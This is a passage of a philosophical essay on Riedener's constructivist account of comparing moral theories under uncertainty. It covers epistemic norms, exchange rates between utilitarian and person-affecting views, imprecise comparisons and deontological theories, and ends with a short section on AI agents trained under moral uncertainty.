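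According to Conservatism, other things equal, one should make the least radical change in credences that accommodates new evidence. Suppose Clara used to be sure that only pleasure matters and then found evidence that beauty has value. The least radical change is to give some credence to the view that beauty also matters and leave her beliefs about pleasure unchanged. If she thought that pleasure was worth twice or half as much on the new theory as on the old one, she would have to allow that she might have misjudged pleasure all along, which nothing she has learned suggests.

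According to Coherence, one should prefer credences that support each other, other things equal. This norm matters most for someone who has an explanation of error, meaning a belief about why she would have been wrong about morality if a given theory were true. (Riedener calls this an "error theory", which usually means the view that all moral claims are false.) Clara may think that if beauty has value, she was insensitive to it. That explanation gives her no reason to doubt her judgement of pleasure. But if her explanation were instead that she had overvalued pleasure because she grew up with nothing else to enjoy, Coherence would favour a lower value for pleasure on the theory that includes beauty. So the norms support Clara's assumption that a hedon is worth the same on both theories, but only as a default.

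On Riedener's view, a comparison is true because ideally reasonable deliberation under these norms would lead to it. The norms don't help people discover comparisons that hold independently. He likens this to constructivism in ethics, as found in John Rawls and Christine Korsgaard, on which moral truth is the outcome of a certain kind of reasoning and not something we detect by reasoning. This doesn't make him a constructivist about morality, since someone can accept his account of comparisons and still think that TU is true or false whatever anybody would conclude about it. In his 2019 paper he even suggests, as a possible rationale for Conservatism, that we may have a fallible faculty for detecting moral facts, which presupposes that there are such facts and would make our existing moral beliefs a kind of evidence.

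All of these norms are open to dispute. Several philosophers reject epistemic conservatism. Simplicity resembles the principle that, without evidence, one should spread one's credence equally over the possibilities, and that principle gives different results depending on how one divides them up. Riedener acknowledges both problems. He also leaves open whether people who follow the norms would settle on a stable comparison or keep revising it. He claims only that some such norms hold and constrain which comparisons are reasonable.

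### Two versions of PAD

The norms can sometimes determine *k*, the number of TU units that one PAD unit is worth. On a welfarist version of PAD, as on TU, the reason to benefit existing people is that their wellbeing matters. The theories disagree only about whether there is also reason to create happy people, much as Clara's theories disagree only about beauty. So by default, a benefit to an existing person counts the same on both, and *k* is the value on TU of the slight benefit in option *b*. With credence 0.4 in TU and 0.6 in PAD, option *a* is the better choice if the happy population is worth more than 2.5 times as much on TU as that slight benefit, which is surely true of a massive population.

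A Kantian version of PAD is harder to compare with TU. On this version, our reasons come from the respect we owe to persons, and harming someone is much worse than failing to help. The book replaces this pair of theories with two axiologies, so that the theorem applies. These are the pleasure theory and a "quasi-deontological" theory on which only complying with duties (such as keeping promises or helping people) is good, and only violating them (such as by killing, robbing or lying) is bad.

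Suppose someone has long believed the pleasure theory and now leans slightly towards the quasi-deontological one. Beneficent acts have value on both theories, so Simplicity favours giving them the same value on each. But if beneficence is a minor matter on the quasi-deontological theory, lying and stealing then have to be enormously bad, and she has to suppose that she may have overlooked this. Conservatism therefore favours scaling the new theory down, so that beneficence is worth less on it than on the pleasure theory. She may then have been wrong about beneficence too, but less wrong overall. Riedener thinks she has to balance these norms against each other and gives no rule for doing so.

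Much can depend on the balance, as an invented case shows. On TU, one harm, one benefit and one created life have the same weight. On a Kantian PAD, one harm weighs as much as ten benefits, and creating a life has no weight. Someone with equal credence in these theories can create three happy lives, but doing so would harm one person.

| | TU | PAD, if the theories agree about harm | PAD, if the theories agree about benefits |
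|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of one harm | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Weight of one benefit | 1 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Weight of one created life | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Three lives created, one person harmed | +2 | −1 | −10 |

If the theories agree about harm, the case for creating the lives outweighs the case against by 2 to 1, and would still outweigh it at any credence in PAD below two thirds. If they agree about benefits, the case against outweighs the case for by 10 to 2, and would still outweigh it at any credence in PAD above one sixth.

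Simplicity doesn't settle which scale is right, because both harms and benefits matter on each theory. Tarsney's Simone had the same problem with a theory that favours the badly off. MacAskill and colleagues include a similar case among the sceptics' arguments.

Riedener's approach uses information that neither theory contains, namely what the person believes about her own mistakes. Suppose she has always been a utilitarian. She might believe that if PAD is true, she idolised helping because she received so little help as a child (an adaptation of one of Riedener's examples). In that case she overrated benefits but was right about harm, so the theories agree about harm and she should create the lives. Or she might believe that if PAD is true, she wrongly dismissed her horror of harming people as squeamishness. In that case she underrated harm but was right about benefits, and she shouldn't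 create the lives.

It is odd that someone's childhood should affect whether she may harm a person for the sake of three new lives. This is less troubling if the explanation is evidence about where her judgement went wrong. But she needs independent reason to believe the explanation, because otherwise she can choose whichever one leads to the answer she wants.

### The influence of prior beliefs

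Conservatism makes comparisons depend on what a person used to believe. Suppose we measure how radical a change is by summing the changes in the weights of a harm, a benefit and a created life. For the lifelong utilitarian, the change is 1.9 if the theories agree about harm and 10 if they agree about benefits, so Conservatism favours agreement about harm. A lifelong Kantian who has come to doubt PAD started with weights of 10 for a harm, 1 for a benefit and 0 for a created life. For her, the change is 19 if the theories agree about harm and 10 if they agree about benefits, so Conservatism favours agreement about benefits. If both women end up with equal credence in TU and PAD, and no other norm intervenes, the former utilitarian should create the three lives and the former Kantian shouldn't.

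A different measure could change the result. If we measure by ratios, the utilitarian was wrong by a factor of ten about either harms or benefits, so neither scale is less radical for her. Riedener doesn't specify a measure, and Conservatism can't settle cases like this one without one.

Riedener denies that dependence on prior beliefs makes truth itself relative. A comparison between someone's theories is a fact about what is best in light of *her* uncertainty, so the two women aren't disagreeing about the same proposition. They can reasonably have credence in different versions of TU and PAD that differ only in how much they weigh against other theories. Unlike the keyed up and calmed down versions of the pleasure theory, these versions don't differ in which attitudes are fitting. This avoids a contradiction, but the two women still get opposite advice about whether to harm someone.

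Riedener also denies that his view is too subjective. Even a person who starts out certain of the Nietzschean axiology has to respect Simplicity and Coherence, and Conservatism constrains her further as she gathers evidence. There may also be norms for her first credences. He argues that the freedom that remains is no greater than on any standard theory of rational belief. Even objective Bayesians, who think strict limits apply to which credences are reasonable before any evidence, accept that these limits don't always single out one set.

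The analogy with ordinary belief is imperfect. Two people who start with different credences about whether a coin is fair can usually toss it until they nearly agree. The two women already agree about how likely TU and PAD are, but they can't test the exchange rate in a similar way, because on Riedener's view there is no independent fact about it to discover. They could tell each other about their lives and try to agree on how people come to be wrong about harm. Coherence might then bring their comparisons closer together, but nothing guarantees that it will.

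Groups raise a further problem. Suppose Albert is certain that only pleasure is good, and Lydia is certain that both pleasure and equality are. A society that wants to take both into account has to know how much is at stake for each person. Riedener proposes applying the norms again from the point of view of society or a neutral decision-maker. The simplest assumption is that Albert and Lydia agree about pleasure and disagree only about equality.

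Explanations of error can help here too. If Lydia thinks unjust harms are especially grave and only she has experienced injustice, either Albert underrated injustice because he hadn't experienced it or Lydia overrated it because she was personally involved. Neither explanation affects the value of pleasure. The former utilitarian and the former Kantian are a harder case for a neutral decision-maker. Simplicity supports agreement about harm and agreement about benefits equally, and there is no shared past for Conservatism to preserve. A group might therefore lack a comparison that each of its members has.

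### Theories with little in common

Riedener expects many comparisons to be rough. He doubts that there is always an exact number of hangnails that is as bad on the pleasure theory as breaking a particular promise is on the quasi-deontological theory. An exact number would usually be arbitrary and so fit badly with the person's other beliefs. It may be reasonable to think only that the number lies within some range. In the invented case, creating the three lives is better at equal credence if a harm on PAD weighs less than 2 TU units, and worse if it weighs more. If the norms determine only that the weight is between 1 and 10, neither option is better in light of the person's uncertainty, so Completeness can fail on Riedener's view.

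Riedener is more confident about Continuity, which would fail if the values on one theory were infinitely more important than those on another. Such a comparison seems more complex than a finite one, and someone who thinks she was merely insensitive to beauty has no reason to believe that beauty is infinitely more important than pleasure.

The norms may provide very little guidance on how to compare some theories. One example is a theory on which nothing matters except keeping bicycle tyres inflated. It shares no values with TU, so there is nothing for Simplicity to equate. A utilitarian who gives it some credence makes the least radical change by giving flat tyres as little weight as possible, but there is no smallest positive weight. She is also unlikely to be able to explain how she could have missed the importance of tyres. This still counts against giving tyres a large weight, which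 is fortunate, since it is surely better to save a life than to inflate a tyre.

The problem also arises for theories that people take seriously. Aboodi (2022), in *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparison*, describes Extani, who doesn't know whether he may eat fish because he is unsure whether to accept W. D. Ross's moral theory or Peter Singer's. Even if Extani found an exact value function endorsed by each philosopher, he would have no reason to think the two functions used the same unit. Aboodi thinks people typically face this difficulty when their uncertainty comes from trusting experts or from disagreement among peers.

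In a contrasting case, Inti is torn between her own intuitions. She feels that animal suffering is negligible compared with human concerns, but suspects this is a prejudice. She assigns −1 to the frustration of going without the fish, whether her intuition is right or wrong. Eating the fish scores 1 if the intuition is right and −6 if it is wrong. She gives the two hypotheses equal credence, so eating has an expected value of −2.5. Avoiding the fish has an expected value of −1, so she avoids it. Aboodi argues that her comparison can be justified because she builds both hypotheses herself, in the same unit and from her own evidence.

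Inti's case fits Riedener's idea that a comparison is grounded in a person's own deliberation. But if Extani has never believed either theory, he has no earlier commitment for Conservatism to preserve, and he may have no explanation of error. He would then have to rely on Simplicity, which helps only if there is one obvious value for the two theories to share.

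## How far does the view support maximizing expected choiceworthiness, for people and for AI systems?

To maximize expected choiceworthiness, someone needs credences in the theories as well as an exchange rate between them, and it is hard to tell the two apart. Suppose a woman's judgements give each TU unit three times the weight of a PAD unit. She might think that TU is three times as likely as PAD and that their units are equal, or that the theories are equally likely and a TU unit is worth three PAD units. This matters for constructivism about comparisons, because norms for exchange rates can apply only if an unlikely theory with large values differs from a likely theory with small ones.

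### Separating credences from stakes

Riedener defines a person's credence in an axiology as the weight she gives it in her m-value judgements, which are her judgements about what is best in light of her uncertainty. We could instead ask people how confident they feel in each axiology, but he thinks the numbers would be fairly arbitrary. Someone might also report zero credence in an axiology but always give it considerable weight in these judgements, in which case she has misjudged her own confidence. The idea comes from Frank Ramsey, who inferred degrees of belief from preferences among gambles. Riedener uses judgements instead of preferences because someone can find an axiology plausible without caring much about moral value.

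He needs two kinds of judgement to split the weight into an exchange rate and her credences. The first kind is about what would be m-better if the axiologies had stated probabilities. (He suggests imagining that God picked the true axiology with a quantum device whose chances we know.) Since the probabilities are given, we can infer the exchange rate from these judgements. The second kind is about what is m-better given her actual uncertainty. Once we know the exchange rate, we can infer her credences from these judgements.

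Riedener's example is a woman who wonders whether to become a vegan. Doing so would raise animal welfare by one unit and lower human welfare by 0.6 units. On one axiology, animal welfare is as valuable as human welfare, and on the other it is half as valuable. She judges that if the two were equally likely, a person's death in the event that the first is true would be exactly as bad as a death in the event that the second is true. So human welfare has the same value on both. She also judges that, as things are, it is equally bad to risk two deaths if the first is true or one death if the second is. Her credences must therefore be 1/3 and 2/3. Becoming a vegan is worth 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 on the first axiology and 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1 on the second, so its expected value is

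1/3 × 0.4 + 2/3 × (−0.1) = 1/15

It is m-better for her to become a vegan, although she thinks it is probably worse.

This method starts from m-value judgements, and Brian Hedden reports having few such intuitions. Riedener replies that most people aren't certain how much equality matters, but would still prefer an equal distribution of wellbeing to a grossly unequal one with a marginally higher total. He adds that where people lack intuitions, there may be no fact to have an intuition about. Hedden's worry applies to the ought-first approach but not to the epistemic norms, which offer a partial way around it. The woman could equate human welfare across her axiologies because that is the simplest assumption, and derive the m-value judgements from that.

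Another objection is that the definition makes EVM trivial. Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg argue, about decision theory in general, that if we define people's credences and values in terms of their preferences, anyone who has them automatically maximizes expected value. Riedener answers that the axioms are demanding and apply to people whose judgements don't yet satisfy them. But he accepts that what he calls Subjectivist EVM requires only coherence. A man who inflates the Nietzschean axiology until he may always do as he pleases can still meet that requirement.

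We need Objectivist EVM to criticise that man. It requires his credences to be the ones his evidence warrants and his comparisons to be the ones the epistemic norms support. Most of the advice about particular choices therefore depends on constructivism or another account of which comparisons are correct.

### Weights without exchange rates

Riedener also describes Weighted Value Maximisation, which gives each axiology a single weight and ranks options by the weighted sum of their values. It needs only the decision-theoretic axioms, a version of the Pareto Condition, and judgements about a person's actual uncertainty. He prefers expected value maximisation (EVM) where it is available, because it lets us say that some axiologies are more likely than others and that evidence bears on how much they should count.

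In practice the difference is smaller than it seems. Suppose one woman has credence 0.75 in TU and 0.25 in PAD, and treats their units as equal. Another has credence 0.5 in each and thinks a TU unit is worth three PAD units. Both give a TU unit three times the weight of a PAD unit, so they will make the same choices. If both then find evidence that is twice as likely on TU as on PAD, and their exchange rates stay fixed, each will give a TU unit six times the weight of a PAD unit, and they will still make the same choices.

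The split matters when someone asks whether these weights are reasonable. The first woman has to show that TU is three times as likely as PAD. The second has to defend the claim that three times as much is at stake on TU as on PAD, perhaps by explaining how she would have been wrong if TU were true. A philosopher who doubts that this claim can be defended could still accept Weighted Value Maximisation. She would then hedge between theories and reject My Favourite Theory without claiming that more is at stake on one theory than on another. The axioms therefore support hedging more securely than they support MEC in particular.

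### Choices that a rough exchange rate leaves open

Both arguments assume Completeness. In his last chapter, Riedener drops it and represents m-value by a set of value functions. One option is at least as m-good as another exactly when its expected value is at least as high on every function in the set. The resulting comparisons have the form "at least *n* times as great" or "at most *n* times as great".

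Suppose that, in the choice between creating the happy population (*a*) and slightly benefiting an existing person (*b*), *a* is better by 10 units on TU and *b* is better by 1 unit on PAD. Suppose also that the norms establish only that a PAD unit is worth between 3 and 9 TU units.

| Credence in TU | Advantage of *a* if a PAD unit is worth 3 | Advantage of *a* if a PAD unit is worth 9 | Better option |
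|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.4 | −5.2 | *b* |
| 0.4 | +2.2 | −1.4 | neither |
| 0.5 | +3.5 | +0.5 | *a* |

Neither option is better at any credence in TU between about 0.23 and 0.47. Outside that range, the rough comparison is good enough.

A rough exchange rate is different from an uncertain one. Someone uncertain about the rate, with credence 0.4 in TU, might divide the remaining 0.6 equally between a version of PAD whose unit is worth 3 TU units and a version whose unit is worth 9. She could then calculate that the case for *b* comes to 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.6 and the case for *a* to 4, so *a* wins. The table is for someone who has no such credences, because good reasoning doesn't support any number in the range over the others.

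The new theorem still excludes theories that can't be compared at all and theories whose values are infinitely more important than those of others. Riedener considers this a much milder restriction than Completeness. But the new theorem, like the earlier ones, can't refute the sceptics.

It also gives no rule for choosing when neither option is better. Jennifer Carr surveys possible rules in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, a paper that doesn't discuss constructivism. One permissive rule allows any option that has the highest expected value on at least one function in the set. At a credence of 0.4 in TU, it permits both *a* and *b*. A more cautious rule selects the option whose lowest expected value across the functions is highest.

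When the theories are precise and only the exchange rate is rough, the cautious rule's choice can depend on the unit of measurement. If we measure everything in TU units and count the worse option on each theory as 0, *a* has an expected value of 4 and *b* has one between 1.8 and 5.4, so the rule selects *a*. In PAD units, *a* has an expected value between 0.44 and 1.33 and *b* has one of 0.6, so the rule selects *b*. Both descriptions contain the same information about the theories. Riedener's theorem does fix a unit, by giving the worst possible outcome a value of 0 and the best a value of 1, but he adopts this convention to simplify the mathematics. It would be odd for the choice of whether to create a population to depend on it.

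The permissive rule gives the same result in either unit, but it can permit a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series. Suppose the same person, with credence 0.4 in TU, can first gain 10 units on TU at a cost of 1 unit on PAD, and later gain 1.1 units on PAD at a cost of 9 units on TU. The rule permits her to turn down the first offer, because it has a negative expected value if a PAD unit is worth 9 TU units. It also permits her to turn down the second, because that offer has a negative expected value if a PAD unit is worth 3 TU units. But accepting both would have gained her 1 unit on TU and 0.1 units on PAD.

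Carr describes a revised rule, proposed by Brian Weatherson, that permits a series of choices only if a single value function supports all of them. Turning down the first offer requires a PAD unit to be worth at least 6.67 TU units, and turning down the second requires it to be worth at most 5.45. No exchange rate satisfies both, so the revised rule forbids her to turn down both offers. This seems the best of the available rules for rough comparisons, but under it, what she may do now can depend on what she did earlier, even if her credences haven't changed.

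### Theories that are themselves imprecise

A moral theory may itself be imprecise, for instance about how much friendship matters compared with honesty. Carr represents such a theory by several value functions, each making it precise in a different way. But to calculate expected value, we need a function that covers all the theories at once, so we have to decide which functions of one theory to pair with which functions of another.

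How we pair the theories' value functions can change what someone may do. In Carr's example, two theories are equally likely and each has two value functions. Under one pairing, act A has an expected value of 4.5 or 0 and act B has one of 1 or 2, so the permissive rule allows both. Under the other pairing, A has an expected value of 2.5 or 2 and B has 1.5 either way, so only A is permissible. Carr asks what in moral reality could make one pairing correct.

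We can't avoid the question by allowing every possible pair, because that would eliminate some comparisons that should hold. Suppose two theories agree completely about self-realization, whose value is imprecise on both, but only one also values happiness. An act that promotes both goods should count for more on the theory that values both. If we allow every pair, some will combine a low value for self-realization on that theory with a high value on the other, and we can no longer say that the act counts for more on the theory that values both.

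Constructivism suggests an answer that Carr doesn't consider. It is simpler to suppose that self-realization is worth the same on both theories, however we make its value precise, and this rules out the unwanted pairs. In Riedener's theorem, each value function also already covers all the theories, so the facts about m-value determine the pairs. This answer is available only where theories share some values, because otherwise Simplicity gives no reason to prefer one pairing to another.

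Carr is drawn to a different solution, which replaces whole theories with hypotheses about the options at hand, such as that an act is acceptable but not praiseworthy, or that it is monstrous. The person stipulates how these hypotheses compare, so she doesn't have to discover how theories compare. Aboodi replies that she still needs to justify her comparisons, and that this problem isn't specific to theories. This seems right, because a woman who fears that eating fish may be monstrous can stipulate what "monstrous" means and still ask whether her evidence supports giving any credence to something that bad.

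Aboodi's demand for justification also applies to constructivism, because constructivism is meant to explain what justifies a comparison. Carr's puzzle arises for any account of comparisons that allows imprecise theories.

### Do deontological theories fit the axioms?

MEC is supposed to cover moral theories of every kind, but Riedener's theorems cover only axiologies. He considers extending them to theories about which options are morally preferable, and concludes that many deontological theories don't satisfy the axioms. He thinks other defenders of MEC have underestimated this problem. Ross, for example, wrote that we can construct a value function for any theory that gives advice about uncertain cases and meets minimal coherence conditions.

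Transitivity causes trouble for person-affecting views, and so perhaps for PAD. One such view compares two worlds by the total wellbeing of the people who exist in both.

| World | Therese's wellbeing | Philine's wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| W1 | 2 | does not exist |
| W2 | 1 | 3 |
| W3 | does not exist | 2 |
| W4 | 3 | 1 |

W1 is preferable to W2 because Therese has 2 instead of 1. W2 is preferable to W3, and W3 to W4, because of Philine. But W4 is preferable to W1 because Therese has 3 instead of 2.

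We can break the circle by treating "W1 when the alternative was W2" and "W1 when the alternative was W4" as different outcomes. The view then leaves many pairs of outcomes unranked, since nobody could ever have to choose between them. Riedener thinks this is acceptable, because his later theorem doesn't require Completeness.

The same move fails for Continuity and Independence. Many people think it is permissible to impose a tiny risk of death on someone for a minor pleasure, such as driving to a restaurant, but that a considerable risk violates her rights. Suppose the threshold is 1%, that violating rights is always worse than not violating them, and that otherwise fewer expected deaths are preferable. A 1% risk of killing Juliette is then preferable to a 1% risk of killing both Lenardo and Valerine, which is preferable to killing Juliette for certain. Continuity requires some mixture of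 the two options involving Juliette to be preferable to the middle option. But every such mixture exposes her to a risk above 1%, which violates her rights and so makes it worse than the middle option.

The conflict with Independence appears when we separately combine a 99% chance of each of the first two options with a 1% chance of killing Juliette for certain. Her risk is then 1% if the first option is the one that endangers Lenardo and Valerine, and 1.99% if it is the one that endangers her. A 1.99% risk violates her rights, so the option that endangers her is preferable on its own but worse in the mixture.

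If we again redescribed the outcomes, to distinguish a death that violates Juliette's rights from one that doesn't, the mixtures would be impossible. They would be acts that violate her rights if they turn out one way but not if they turn out another, and on this view whether an act violates her rights depends on the risk at the time, not on how things turn out. An axiology still has to evaluate such impossible options because it is about the value of outcomes, but a deontological theory is meant to guide choices and has no reason to rank them. Replacing the threshold with a steep but continuous slope would satisfy Continuity, but it would still violate Independence and would abandon the idea that an act either violates someone's rights or doesn't.

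The remaining possibility is to invent verdicts about the impossible options. These verdicts would never affect someone who was certain of the theory, but they would matter to anyone else. Depending on which verdicts we invent, the 1% risk to Lenardo and Valerine could be better than Juliette's certain death by nine tenths, or by one tenth, of the amount by which a 1% risk to Juliette is better than her certain death. If a rival theory favours the opposite choice, switching between these verdicts has the same effect as changing the exchange rate by a factor of nine. Riedener concludes that we would be weighing a different theory from the one we started with.

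We could instead consider all the possible verdicts together, as Carr does for theories that rank options without any information about the size of the gaps between them. But Carr acknowledges that the decision rules then forbid little more than options that are at least as bad as an alternative on every theory and worse on some. Carr also doubts that theories that only rank options are credible. Such a theory can rank giving $5,000 to a malaria charity above giving $4,999, and both above bombing a school, but it can't represent the bombing as *much* worse. A deontologist will presumably also want to say that killing Juliette for certain is much worse than imposing a 1% risk on two people. That would narrow the range, though it wouldn't produce a precise scale.

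These difficulties all concern the axioms, and someone could accept constructivism about comparisons without accepting the axioms. But the difficulties also limit what the epistemic norms can establish. We may infer from simplicity that a benefit to an existing person is worth the same on TU and on PAD. If PAD doesn't determine how much worse a harm is than a missed benefit, we still won't know how much it matters on PAD to avoid harming someone. The calculations for a Kantian PAD avoided this problem only by assuming that one harm weighs as much as ten benefits. A separate problem concerns acts that go beyond duty, which a theory may rank above the alternatives without requiring them.

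### AI systems

Adrien Ecoffet and Joel Lehman trained artificial agents to act on several moral theories in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2021). They gave each theory a credence and its own numerical scores, and set the scale between theories in two ways. One method uses a limited supply of votes, cast on each theory's behalf, to decide what the agent does. The other divides each theory's scores by their spread, much like the equal-variance rule that MacAskill and colleagues use when theories can't be compared. Neither method requires a judgement about how much is at stake on each theory.

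Riedener writes about people, so we have to infer what his norms would require of AI systems. Conservatism applies only if an agent has earlier moral beliefs to preserve, and Coherence depends in large part on explanations of error. An agent that gets its theories and credences from its designers has neither, so it would have to rely on Simplicity, as Extani does.

The designers could use their own beliefs and explanations of error instead, or follow Riedener's suggestion for groups and apply the norms from a neutral point of view. Either way, they would have to defend the exchange rate as their own. If a system did form moral beliefs in training, Conservatism could make its exchange rates depend on which beliefs it formed first. The order of the training material would then matter as a person's upbringing does, but the developers might have chosen that order for reasons unrelated to ethics.
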